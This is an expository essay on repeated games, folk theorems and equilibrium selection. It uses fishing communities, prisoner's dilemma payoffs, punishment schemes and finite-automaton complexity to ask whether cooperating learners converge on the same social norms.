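# Folk theorems, multiple equilibria and whether cooperating agents converge on the same norms

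## Repeated games, social norms and what it would mean to converge

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. In a repeated game, the same parties meet again and again, and each can respond to how the others behaved earlier. Repetition explains fairly easily how self-interested parties can cooperate without a court or police force to make them, but it explains much less about why a group cooperates in one particular way. This is because results known as folk theorems imply that patient players can sustain a very wide range of arrangements. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about why a group ends up with one arrangement rather than another, and about whether other groups, or other kinds of learner, would end up with the same one.

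Two fishing communities illustrate the problem. At Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, about a hundred fishermen worked 45 small boats in the late 1970s, and there were few good places to net migrating fish. From 1960 on, a growing number of net fishermen crowded those places and cut off one another's catch. According to *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case study in the SES Library at Arizona State University, they ended the conflict after about fifteen years by taking turns. Each September everyone who wanted to fish met in a coffee house, agreed on a list of named sites and drew lots for starting positions. Each fisherman then moved one site east every day until January, when the fish reversed direction and the fishermen began moving one site west every day.

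Lobster fishers at Punta Allen, on Mexico's Caribbean coast, divided up the sea instead. They catch spiny lobster under artificial shelters they build and set on the seabed, and in the early days they stole from each other's shelters. Then a fisherman who had once been a farmer marked off a patch of water as he would have marked off a field, and others copied him. Sosa-Cordero, Liceaga-Correa and Seijo, in *The Punta Allen lobster fishery*, report 101 such plots in early 2006, in a cooperative of about 80 members. Members without a plot got access by joining a working team. This cooperation wasn't automatic. Further north on the same coast, fishers used the same shelters but let anyone harvest from them, including people who had built none, and within fifteen years that way of fishing had collapsed.

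Both communities mostly stopped fighting over the catch, but they did so under different rules. A Punta Allen fisherman who stayed on one good site all season in Alanya would have been cheating, and an Alanya fisherman who moved one plot east each morning in Punta Allen would have been stealing.

Some of this difference comes from the fish and the gear. Nets are easy to move and lobster shelters are not, so the choice of rule was not arbitrary in the two cases. A small model gives a cleaner comparison. *Community-level natural resource management institutions* (Kaivanto, 2018) works through a game from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues, in which two fishers each choose between two sites. Say the sites are worth 8 and 6 to a fisher who has one alone, and half that to each fisher if both choose the same one. Under fixed plots the fishers earn 8 and 6, and neither gains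 by moving, since the one on the poorer site would drop from 6 to 4. If they swap sites every day they average 7 each, and again neither gains by breaking the pattern. Two different rules therefore work in the same fishery, with the same total catch.

If the sites are instead worth 14 and 6, fixed plots fail, because the fisher with the poorer site can get at least 7 by moving to the better one, whatever the other does. Taking daily turns gives each fisher an average of 10, which patient fishers will not want to lose. An arrangement that gives one fisher two days on the better site for each day the other gets would also last, with daily averages of about 11.3 and 8.7. Circumstances therefore eliminate some rules but still leave several that could work.

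### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

The mathematical structure of the fishing game differs considerably from that of the prisoner's dilemma, according to *The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems*. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the harder case, in which each side has a reason to cheat every single time. Two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect, and their points (Player 1's first) are these:

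| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is better either way, so it *dominates* cooperating, and the same holds for Player 2. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that, for this argument, each player only needs to know his own payoffs and need not assume that the other is rational.

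A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. When the game is played once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not one because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind a hundred times, and the colleagues did not defect on every round. John Nash commented on a draft of the report, and his comments, which Flood printed as a ten-sentence footnote, anticipated a surprising amount of the later theory. Nash distinguished games with a known last round from games without one. If the players know which round is last, both should defect on it, because defecting there has no later consequences. But then nothing they do on the ninety-ninth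 round can affect the hundredth, so they should defect on that round too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Nash doubted that people could reason backwards through a hundred moves, which seems right. If the players never know which round is last, they have no final round from which to start this reasoning.

The single encounter is the *stage game*, and the *repeated game* is that game played over and over with the same payoffs. The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, three points in the next round are worth 2.7 now. Nash saw that a fixed chance of the game ending after each round has the same effect, so δ = 0.9 can also mean that each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another.

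A *strategy* in the repeated game is a complete plan, with a move for every possible history of play. "Always defect" is one. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the first defection by either player and then defects for good. *Tit-for-tat* starts by cooperating and afterwards copies the other player's last move. Two grim players at δ = 0.9 cooperate for ever, and each collects 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which sums to 30. Here are the totals when each player picks either grim trigger or constant defection:

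| | Player 2: grim trigger | Player 2: always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: grim trigger** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **Player 1: always defect** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

The best reply to a grim player is to cooperate for as long as the game lasts, which earns 30 rather than 14, and the best reply to a constant defector is to defect, which earns 10 rather than 9. Two grim players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, as are two constant defectors, and no strategy is dominant any more. Each player now has to work out which equilibrium the other expects. The problem was originally the temptation to defect, but now it is largely one of coordination, and whatever settles it is called *equilibrium selection*.

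Grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the players are patient enough. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), and defecting against a grim player is worth 5 now plus δ/(1 − δ) from the rounds of mutual defection that follow. The first is at least as large as the second exactly when δ is at least 1/2.

A known weakness of Nash equilibrium is that it permits threats that nobody would want to carry out. Two tit-for-tat players, still at δ = 0.9, are in Nash equilibrium because neither gains by defecting if the other follows the plan. But if Player 1 defects once anyway, the plan has Player 2 defect in the next round while Player 1, copying Player 2's previous move, cooperates. They then swap roles every round forever. Player 2 gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of about 26.3. If Player 2 did not punish the defection, both would return to steady cooperation, worth 30 to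 Player 2. Player 2 would therefore rather not punish, and Player 1 can anticipate this.

*Subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such cases. It requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that would not occur if both players followed those strategies. Grim trigger meets this requirement at δ = 0.9. Once both players are defecting, a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of the 1 from defecting, so each has reason to keep defecting.

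### What a norm is, and what it is not

Setman and Kelly (2020) describe norms as the social rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for members of a community. This description does not explain why people comply. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, as summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*, holds that people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they have the right expectations about others, both empirical (what people in fact do) and normative (what people think one ought to do). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* mentions a related idea, which it traces to the economist Thomas Schelling, that norms are clusters of self-fulfilling expectations. People produce the behaviour because they expect it, which makes the expectation correct.

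For the purposes of repeated games, a social norm is a shared rule of conduct backed by expectations about what others do and how they respond to breaches. This narrow definition leaves out people who follow the rule out of conscience when nobody is looking, unless the group instilled that conscience. But it closely fits the concept of equilibrium, which is also a pattern that each person has reason to follow as long as the others do.

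Different norms can yield the same average payoffs, but the people who follow them may still fail to cooperate with each other. For example, partners in one village might take turns exploiting each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where by custom the older partner defects on odd-numbered rounds and the younger on even ones. Each averages 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation but far more than the 1 from mutual defection. In the next village, the custom might be reversed, with the same average payoffs. If an older person from the first village plays a younger one from the second, each expects to be the only one to defect on round one, so both defect. If each treats the other's defection as a breach and punishes it by defecting from then on, both get 1 point a round from the start.

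A norm is also distinct from the strategy that enforces it. A pair of grim players behaves exactly like a pair of tit-for-tat players until someone defects. Both pairs follow the rule "cooperate", but they would respond differently to a breach. Fishing communities also enforce similar rules in different ways. In Alanya, each participant had to fish only at the site the draw and the calendar gave him. A man who broke this rule had to answer for it at the coffee house and faced social pressure, sometimes threats of violence, and possibly exclusion from later draws. Cod fishermen in Newfoundland also drew lots for their sites each year, but according to Kaivanto, they tended to avoid confronting an offender and reported him to the federal fisheries officer, who mediated.

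### Three senses of convergence

Suppose that two populations of learners that have never had contact each spend a long time among other agents in situations like these. They might converge on the same payoffs, with both averaging about 3 points a round, for example. Rasmusen, an economist writing on the folk theorem, observes that the literature defines an "outcome" of a repeated game as a set of payoffs averaged over its course. By that definition, the two villages with opposite customs have reached the same outcome.

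Convergence on the same rule of conduct is far more demanding. It requires members of both populations to do the same thing in the same circumstances, so that someone could move from one to the other without offending anyone. Neither the villages nor the two fisheries meet this standard.

The populations might instead share only a general concept of sustained cooperation, the *enforcement logic*, in which breaches are noticed and the breaker loses more later than they gain now. Alanya and Punta Allen both had this structure. In Alanya, fishermen worked closely spaced sites every day and spotted an interloper at once. In Punta Allen, fishers watched the plots themselves, and Sosa-Cordero and colleagues credit a cooperative with rigorous enforcement. A learner can understand this logic and still behave badly, for example by stealing only when no one is likely to notice.

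The claim under challenge is that cooperative norms are *natural abstractions*, meaning summaries of the world that many different learners would arrive at because of the world's structure rather than quirks in how they learn. Temperature is a plausible example, since it helps anyone predict how a gas behaves without tracking every molecule. The argument for norms is that all learners in a world of many agents face the same basic problem of how to gain from cooperation without being exploited. If that problem has a definite structure, sufficiently capable learners should discover it and come to recognise, and perhaps follow, the same cooperative norms, whatever they are made of and wherever they started. If the claim is true of rules of conduct, an outsider could predict much of how an unfamiliar population treats its members from the structure of their situation alone, but if it is true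 only of the logic of enforcement, the outsider could predict that there will be rules and consequences without knowing which rules.

Theorists disagree about what determines which norm a group adopts. On the reading closest to the folk theorems, repetition doesn't select a norm, so something outside the repeated game must. Some theorists appeal to simplicity, on the grounds that complicated strategies are hard to run and players will drop the parts they never use. Others ask which norms survive when partners can renegotiate their way out of a punishment or defect by accident. Those who study conventions tend to say that a group keeps doing whatever its members happened to start doing. Schelling pointed to salience, arguing that people who need to match one another choose what stands out. Another school treats norms as shared signals, like the lots at Alanya, from which each person can work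 out their own part. Some researchers hold that cooperating groups everywhere arrive at substantially the same rules because they face the same few problems.

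## Folk theorems and the view that repetition leaves the norm open

The sequences of points that different rules produce are easier to compare as averages than as discounted totals. A player who gets 3 points in every round has a total of 3/(1 − δ), so multiplying a total by (1 − δ) gives the constant number of points per round that would be worth the same. On this scale, two grim-trigger players get 3 each. Someone who defects against a grim partner gets 5(1 − δ) + δ, which is 1.4 at δ = 0.9 and 3 at δ = 1/2, the threshold for grim trigger.

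No other strategy could sustain steady cooperation between less patient players, because grim trigger already uses the worst punishment available. If one player, Column, defects in every round, the other player, Row, does best by defecting too, and gets 1 point a round. This is Row's *minmax payoff*, the lowest payoff that the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible. No equilibrium can give Row less, since Row could always switch to constant defection. Column's minmax payoff is also 1.

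Players can change their average payoffs by mixing the four outcomes of the stage game over time. If they spend half their rounds on mutual cooperation (3, 3) and half with Row exploiting Column (5, 0), they average 4 and 1.5. Average payoffs are *feasible* if some pattern of play can produce them. On a graph with Row's payoff on one axis and Column's on the other, the feasible payoffs fill a four-sided figure with corners at (1, 1), (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5). Payoffs are *individually rational* if each player gets at least the minmax payoff, which is 1 in this game. The feasible payoffs that meet this condition form a kite with corners at (1, 1), (4⅓, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4⅓), which covers two-thirds of the original area.

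Row reaches the corner at 4⅓ by defecting in two rounds out of three while Column always cooperates, which leaves Column no better off than under constant mutual defection. If Row defected every time, Column would get 0, and the payoffs would fall outside the kite that the folk theorems cover.

### Three rules backed by the same threat

Suppose δ = 0.9. Row and Column might follow one of three rules: steady cooperation, taking turns to exploit each other, or a lopsided rule that favours Row. Under each rule, if either player departs from it, both defect in every later round, which is the same credible threat as in grim trigger.

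Steady cooperation gives each player 3, against 1.4 for defecting, so it holds comfortably.

Under turn-taking, Row defects in odd rounds and Column in even ones, while the other cooperates. Row averages 2.63 and Column 2.37, because Row goes first. Only the player whose turn it is to cooperate has any reason to break the rule. By complying, that player gets 0 now, 5 in the next round, 0 in the one after and so on, which averages 2.37. Defecting would raise the 0 to 1, but the player would then get 1 in every later round, for an average of 1. In general, complying averages 5δ/(1 + δ), which is at least 1 whenever δ is at least 1/4.

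So turn-taking requires less patience than steady cooperation. A player who defects immediately gains 1 point, compared with 2 under steady cooperation. Players with δ between 1/4 and 1/2 can sustain turn-taking but not steady cooperation, even though steady cooperation gives them a total of 6 points a round and turn-taking only 5.

Under the lopsided rule, Column cooperates in every round. Row cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. Without discounting, Row would average 4 and Column 1.5; at δ = 0.9 the figures are 3.95 and 1.58. Row has no reason to depart from this. Column's incentives depend on the round:

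- **Even rounds, when Row defects.** If Column complies, the payoffs are 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, an average of 1.42. Defecting gives 1 now and 1 from then on. Complying is better as long as δ is at least 1/2.
- **Odd rounds, when Row cooperates.** If Column complies, the payoffs are 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, an average of 1.58. Defecting gives 5 now and 1 from then on, an average of 1.4. Complying is better only if 3/(1 + δ) is at least 5(1 − δ) + δ, which requires δ of about 0.84.

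Column is therefore most tempted to break the rule when Row cooperates, because Column can exploit Row only in those rounds.

| Rule | Row's average at δ = 0.9 | Column's average at δ = 0.9 | Lowest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady cooperation | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Taking turns | 2.63 | 2.37 | 0.25 |
| Row exploits Column every second round | 3.95 | 1.58 | 0.84 |

The lopsided rule allows Row to defect half the time but forbids Column from ever defecting, even in a round when Row defects. Swapping the players' roles gives a fourth equilibrium, in which Column exploits Row, and nothing in the game favours either lopsided equilibrium over the other.

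### From the 1950s result to credible punishment

Game theorists in the 1950s widely knew that patient players could sustain any payoffs in a region like this kite, but nobody had published the result, so it became known as the "folk theorem". Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state it for any number of players. For any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their minmax payoff, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those average payoffs if the players are patient enough.

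The short proof starts with a set of target payoffs and a pattern of play that produces them. Everyone follows the pattern. If one player departs from it, all the others switch permanently to actions that hold that player to the minmax payoff. Departing can bring only a limited gain in one round, but it lowers the player's payoff in every later round. With δ close enough to 1, the losses outweigh the gain.

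The proof does not show whether the other players would carry out the punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma they would, but in other games punishing a player can lower the punishers' own payoffs. James Friedman's 1971 theorem avoids this problem by using a milder threat. After a player deviates, everyone returns to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game and stays there. The threat is credible because no player can gain by deviating alone from such an equilibrium. Friedman claimed only that his strategies formed a Nash equilibrium, as Fudenberg and Maskin note, but they are also subgame perfect.

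Friedman's theorem covers only payoffs that everyone prefers to some equilibrium of the stage game. This restriction hardly matters in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is its one-shot equilibrium and also gives each player the minmax payoff. All three rules above use Friedman's threat.

In other games the gap is wide. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity, or zero if they sell more than 12. In the one-shot equilibrium, each sells 4 and earns 16. Suppose instead that they follow a rule under which the larger firm sells 6 and the smaller sells 3. The price is then 3, so they earn 18 and 9. Friedman's threat to return to the one-shot equilibrium doesn't deter the smaller firm, which would earn 16 there. But 9 is still well above the minmax payoff of zero, which either firm can impose on the other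 by selling 12 and driving the price to zero.

Fudenberg and Maskin closed this gap. In their solution for two players, both respond to any departure by limiting each other's payoff as much as they can for a fixed number of rounds, then return to the original rule. If either departs during the punishment, the count starts again. In the example, the larger firm could gain 2.25 once by selling 4.5 instead of 6, but one round in which both firms flood the market would cost it 18. Neither firm can earn anything in that round however much it sells, and refusing to take part only delays the return to the original rule.

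With three or more players the problem is harder, because the group may have no way to keep everyone's payoff low at once. The punishers then need a reason to punish one offender when doing so lowers their own payoffs. An earlier solution, due to Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley and to Ariel Rubinstein, was to punish anyone who failed to punish, then anyone who failed to punish that person, and so on. This works if players don't discount the future, but it can fail if they do. If punishing hurts the punisher more than the offender, each level of punishment has to be more severe than the one before, and lengthening the punishment eventually adds almost nothing because the extra rounds are too far away to matter.

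Fudenberg and Maskin's alternative was to reward the punishers:

1. Everyone follows the chosen rule.
2. If one player departs, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff for long enough to wipe out the gain.
3. Everyone then moves permanently to a new pattern of play, which gives the offender less than the original rule did and gives each punisher a small bonus.
4. If someone departs during step 2 or step 3, the group goes back to step 2 with that player as the new offender.

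The bonus is measured against what the same player would get as the offender. A player who refuses to punish might avoid large losses for a few rounds, but then becomes the next target and loses the bonus in every round after the punishment ends. The bonus can be tiny, because a patient enough player will still prefer a small gain in every later round to avoiding large losses now.

The group must be able to reward punishers without rewarding the offender equally. Fudenberg and Maskin give a counterexample where this is impossible because all three players always get the same payoff. Each player picks one of two options, and all get 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, but then they also get 0. The minmax payoff is therefore 0, yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game averages less than 1/4. Such games are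 unusual, and the theorem needs no such condition for two players.

### Rules for whole populations

Most norms govern more than two people, many of whom rarely meet. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, considered what punishment can do in larger groups. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992), they reached a conclusion close to that of the folk theorems, which is that punishment can allow any behaviour to evolve, not only cooperation.

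Suppose each person loses 1 point a round by following a rule, and the neighbours take 3 points from anyone who breaks it. Following the rule then leaves a person 2 points better off than breaking it. This is true whether the rule has people clear a shared irrigation ditch or wear a painful collar, because the calculation doesn't include the benefit to the group. Punishment strong enough to stabilise a useful rule can therefore stabilise a useless or harmful one too.

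This leaves the question of why anyone punishes. Henrich and Boyd (2001) report Boyd and Richerson's finding that punishment can spread at first if punishers privately gain more from it than they lose, but that it can't then exceed a modest frequency. Punishers benefit everyone, so people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can exploit them. Yet Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, cite laboratory and field evidence that people punish non-cooperators even in one-off encounters. But explaining why people punish wouldn't by itself limit which rules they enforce.

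Economists have also proved folk theorems for populations whose members meet different partners in each round. The person you cheat today may never see you again, so somebody else has to punish you. Hasker (2007), in *Social norms and choice*, describes a strategy that the economist Michihiro Kandori used in 1992 for partners who meet at random. Everyone can see whether a person is in good or bad standing. People in good standing cooperate with one another. Anyone who breaks the rules goes into bad standing for two rounds, during which they must cooperate with partners in good standing, who defect against them. Two people in bad standing both defect. Breaking the rules again restarts the two rounds.

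In Hasker's example, players get 2 each from mutual cooperation and 0 each from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the victim gets −2. An offender who has just begun the two rounds of making amends would gain 2 points now by defecting instead. But the offender would then have to make amends again two rounds later, when they would otherwise have been back in good standing, and would lose 4 points in that round. Complying is therefore at least as good as defecting if 4δ² is at least 2, which requires δ to be at least about 0.71. Players need to know only a stranger's current status, not their full history.

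Kandori's strategy can fail once people choose their partners. Players in bad standing are attractive partners, because they have to cooperate while the other player defects. Hasker constructs a case with four players, three of whom have just broken the rules, in which players in better standing choose first. An offender paired with the one innocent player can break the rules again and so avoid that player in the next round. This postpones the loss from making amends, which makes defecting the better choice at every discount factor below 1.

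Hasker repairs the strategy by having the group punish only the most recent offender in any encounter and forgive the others. Partners refuse to deal with the offender for a time and then permanently offer worse terms. The folk theorem then holds for any population size and any way of forming partnerships, as long as the payoffs of different roles, such as buyer and seller, are not rescaled versions of each other. So moving from pairs to markets doesn't narrow the range of possible norms much. Patient buyers and sellers who know one another's reputations could sustain any constant pattern of dealing that leaves everyone better off than not trading.

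### Why a norm can be stable without being the only one

Repetition explains why people keep to a rule once they expect others to keep to it. This explanation works equally well for steady cooperation, for turn-taking and for Row's exploitation of Column, so it can't explain why a group has one of these rules rather than another. Someone who knew every payoff and the exact discount factor could eliminate some rules, but many would remain. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) describes the set of equilibrium outcomes in such situations as typically "essentially unrestricted".

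This counts against the expectation that sufficiently capable learners will end up with the same norms. Better reasoning doesn't shrink the set of equilibria, and more patience can enlarge it, since the lopsided rule becomes possible only when δ reaches about 0.84. Two populations of perfect reasoners could both understand the same game completely and follow opposite rules without either making a mistake.

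Rasmusen proves that any sequence of actions, over any finite number of rounds, can occur in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough and a fairly weak condition on the game holds. This answers the objection that folk theorems are about average payoffs, and that behaviour might stay within narrower limits even if the averages vary widely. For example, suppose Row defects on a cooperating Column for the first ten rounds, after which both cooperate forever, and any departure leads to permanent defection. At δ = 0.9, going along with this is worth 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.05, to Column at the start, while refusing is worth 1, so Column goes along. An observer who saw only the first ten rounds would see Column cooperate every time and receive nothing.

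Rasmusen concludes, rightly it seems, that showing a pattern of behaviour to be an equilibrium is not enough to explain it, and that a theorist must also say why it is more plausible than the many alternatives. Subgame perfection does still rule out some strategies. Tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect at δ = 0.9, but grim trigger is, and two players using it would cooperate in every round, just as two tit-for-tat players would. Requiring threats to be credible therefore restricts the threats players can make much more than it restricts the behaviour anyone would see.

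The assumption of patience is easier to challenge. At δ = 0.7 the lopsided rule fails, while steady cooperation and turn-taking survive. At δ = 0.4 steady cooperation fails too. Limited patience therefore eliminates some norms, but it doesn't reliably favour the fairest or most productive ones.

Cooperation can also fail if players are patient only at the beginning. Benoît and Krishna describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the chance of another round starts near certainty and gradually falls towards one half. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0 and the victim of a lone defector loses 3. If the lone defector gets 5, constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome, because grim trigger requires at least a 0.6 chance of another round. The chance eventually drops below that, so cooperation fails late in the game and, by backward induction, in every earlier round. If the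 lone defector gets 4, grim trigger requires a chance of only 0.5. The chance always stays slightly above that, so sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs.

A known last round destroys cooperation in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma because the stage game has only one equilibrium. The fishing game with sites worth 8 and 6 has more than one, since either fisher could have the better site in equilibrium. Two fishers facing a season of known length could therefore agree that anyone who breaks their rule gets the poorer site for the last few weeks. Benoît and Krishna proved in the 1980s that a folk theorem holds for long finite games of this kind.

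Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a small doubt about the other player's rationality is enough to restore multiple equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that, for two players, almost any payoffs inside the region can arise in a long finite game if each player has a small chance of being irrational in the right way. They suggested that one might judge an equilibrium by how plausible the required irrationality is. Benoît and Krishna later showed that this doesn't work, because a single kind of irrationality, complete indifference among all outcomes, can support all of these equilibria.

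Enforcement also requires the group to find out who broke the rule and to punish that person in particular. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) proves a version of the theorem for players who see only noisy public evidence, provided the evidence can distinguish one player's departures from another's. Being able to single out an offender may matter more than observing everyone perfectly. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) considers large populations in which each person has a small chance of being someone who always defects. A rational person could imitate these defectors, and in a large population one more of them would hardly change anything. If the defectors do better than the average member, everyone would rather imitate them, and cooperation collapses.

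Cooperation can survive only if the group can push a defector's payoff below the average. The group can't do this when people meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma without knowing whom they face, so cooperation fails however well they observe what happens afterwards. If people recognise their partners, they can defect on the offender and cooperate with everyone else. Sugaya and Wolitzky find a similar result for voluntary contributions to a public good. In a large population, rewards for contributors aren't enough to sustain contributions, but fines that a non-contributor can't refuse can sustain them.

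These limits are serious and probably exclude many large anonymous groups. But they give little support to the idea that repetition leads to one particular norm, because in these models people defect when the conditions fail, and many cooperative rules are still possible when they hold.

A different complaint is that the theorems can't be tested. In Enfascination's *Economic game theory's “folk theorem” is not empirically relevant*, a researcher who studies how people learn in repeated games argues that a game theorist could respond to any finding by saying that the folk theorem allowed for it. The post quotes the economist Franklin Fisher, who wrote in 1989 that more or less any sensible outcome could be the answer. This is nearly correct as a description of the theorem, which no experiment could refute because it is mathematics. But applying it to real people requires assumptions that can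 be tested. If a pair with δ well below 1/2 kept cooperating steadily in the prisoner's dilemma, or if Column accepted an average payoff below 1 indefinitely, then the assumption that they were patient, self-interested players of that game would be wrong. Fisher's complaint also fits the view that repetition leaves the norm open, because on that view explaining any particular norm requires facts about the people and their circumstances that the theorem leaves out.

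The hardest objection to answer is that the theorems prove equilibria exist but don't describe how anyone reaches one. Each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, but the proofs don't explain how players come to know what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Maskin's construction for three or more players requires everyone to know the rule, how long each punishment lasts and which pattern of play follows it for each possible offender. People who had never discussed these details would be unlikely to settle on the same ones. They might not even be able to work out a version, since nobody has found an efficient method for computing the required strategies in the general case.

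## Simplicity as a way of choosing among equilibria

Fudenberg and Maskin's punishment schemes for three or more players are long and detailed, and following one takes memory and attention. If players drop any part of a plan that earns them nothing, many of the equilibria that the folk theorems allow may disappear. How many disappear depends heavily on how we define simplicity.

### Strategies as small machines

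Economists often measure a strategy's complexity by writing it as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and a transition rule determines the next state from the current state and the other player's latest move.

Grim trigger needs two states, friendly and hostile. The machine starts in the friendly state, where it cooperates, and stays there as long as the partner cooperates. If the partner defects, the machine moves permanently to the hostile state, where it defects. Tit-for-tat has the same two states and differs in only one transition: it returns to the friendly state when the partner cooperates again. Constant defection needs only one state. A strategy that punishes a defection for exactly three rounds and then forgives needs at least four, because the machine has to count the rounds.

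Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that patient players who are required to use such machines can still sustain practically every payoff in the kite. He therefore also assumes that each state carries a tiny maintenance fee, whether or not the machine ever uses it. The fee is so small that a player would never give up any payoff to avoid it, but if two machines earn the same, the player picks the one with fewer states. Players in this model care about their long-run average payoff, so no single round matters to them.

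### Why unused threats disappear

Suppose Row and Column both use grim trigger. Neither machine ever enters its hostile state, so Row can delete that state and still earn 3 a round with a one-state machine that always cooperates. Column's best reply to this machine is constant defection, which earns 5 a round. Two grim triggers are therefore no longer an equilibrium. The same is true of two tit-for-tats, which also never enter their hostile states.

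Rubinstein compares this with organisations and human abilities that decay without regular use. In his model, a punishment lasts only if the players also need the same states for ordinary play. Something similar may have helped at Alanya, where people used the coffee house both to hold the yearly draw and to deal with rule-breakers.

Taking turns to defect meets this requirement. In the simplest case of Rubinstein's construction, each player has a machine with two states:

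- **Taking.** The machine defects. If the partner cooperates, it moves to the giving state. If the partner defects, it stays in the taking state.
- **Giving.** The machine cooperates, then moves to the taking state whatever the partner does.

Row starts by taking and Column starts by giving, so they swap roles every round and average 2.5 each. If Column refuses to give, Row just goes on taking until Column does. Row's threat needs no extra state, because it uses the state in which Row defects anyway. Column's possible replies to Row's machine include these:

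| Column's machine | States | Column's payoffs, round by round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns | 2 | 0, 5, 0, 5 ... | 2.5 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 0, 3, 0, 3 ... | 1.5 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 ... | 1 |

No machine gets more than 2.5 against Row's, and every one-state machine gets less. Row faces the same choice, so the pair is an equilibrium.

### From a region to two lines

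Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, worked out which payoffs survive when players prefer smaller machines. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, set out the argument in three steps:

1. Against a machine with ten states, a player never needs more than ten, because it is enough to choose one move for each state the other machine can be in. In equilibrium, both machines therefore have the same number of states.
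2. Neither machine returns to a state before it has completed its cycle. If it did, a player could cut out the rounds between the two visits and get the same average from a smaller machine.
3. Whenever one player changes moves, the other does too. Suppose Column cooperated in two successive rounds while Row cooperated and then defected. Column could use a single state for both rounds and let Row's change of move show when to leave it.

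The repeating part of play can therefore mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or rounds in which Row exploits Column with rounds in which Column exploits Row, but it can't combine the two kinds of mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, the kite shrinks to a cross, with one line from (1, 1) to (3, 3) and the other from (4, 1) to (1, 4).

Simplicity removes most of the kite's area. It eliminates the lopsided rule under which Row defects every second round and Column always cooperates, because the payoffs of 4 and 1.5 are on neither line. But the remaining outcomes are no fairer, and some are still lopsided. If Row exploits Column in two rounds out of three and Column exploits Row in the third, Row averages 3⅓ and Column 1⅔, which is on the second line.

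Steady cooperation survives only if players use their punishments at the start, since they have to use them at some point. In this game, each machine could defect for two rounds and then cooperate, going back to the beginning if its partner ever departs from the sequence. Once cooperation begins, a player who always defects earns 5, 1, 1 and so on, an average of 2⅓, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. A player who deletes one of the opening states can no longer reach steady cooperation. One opening round would not be enough, because constant defection would then earn 1, 5, 1, 5 and so on, which also averages 3 and needs only one state. Hernández and Solan suggest reading the opening hostilities as a signal of strength.

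Rubinstein's earlier paper rules out even this version, because it lets players replace their machines during the game. Once the opening is over, neither player expects to need those states again, so both drop them and cooperation breaks down. Cooperation also fails if the cycle includes some rounds of mutual defection. A player who defects when both should cooperate only moves the partner's machine to another point in the same cycle, and Rubinstein proves that at least one such jump is profitable. The remaining possibilities are constant defection and the part of the second line where both players get more than 1, so players can sustain turn-taking but not steady cooperation, even though steady cooperation is more productive.

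Whether players can simplify as they go along therefore matters a great deal. People probably can, since they forget procedures they no longer use, so the earlier model is more realistic in this respect. But both models assume that nobody defects by accident. Occasional accidents would give players a reason to keep a punishment they otherwise never use.

### Other ways of counting complexity

The turn-taking machines remain in equilibrium partly because Rubinstein's measure of complexity counts states but not transitions. A machine in the taking state checks whether its partner cooperated, but in equilibrium the partner always does. If checking also counts as complexity, Row can switch to a simpler machine that alternates between defecting and cooperating without looking at Column's moves, and get the same payoff. Column can then defect constantly and average 3 instead of 2.5, so turn-taking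 is not an equilibrium either. *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity* (Banks and Sundaram, 1990) is the usual reference for this argument, which leaves only constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

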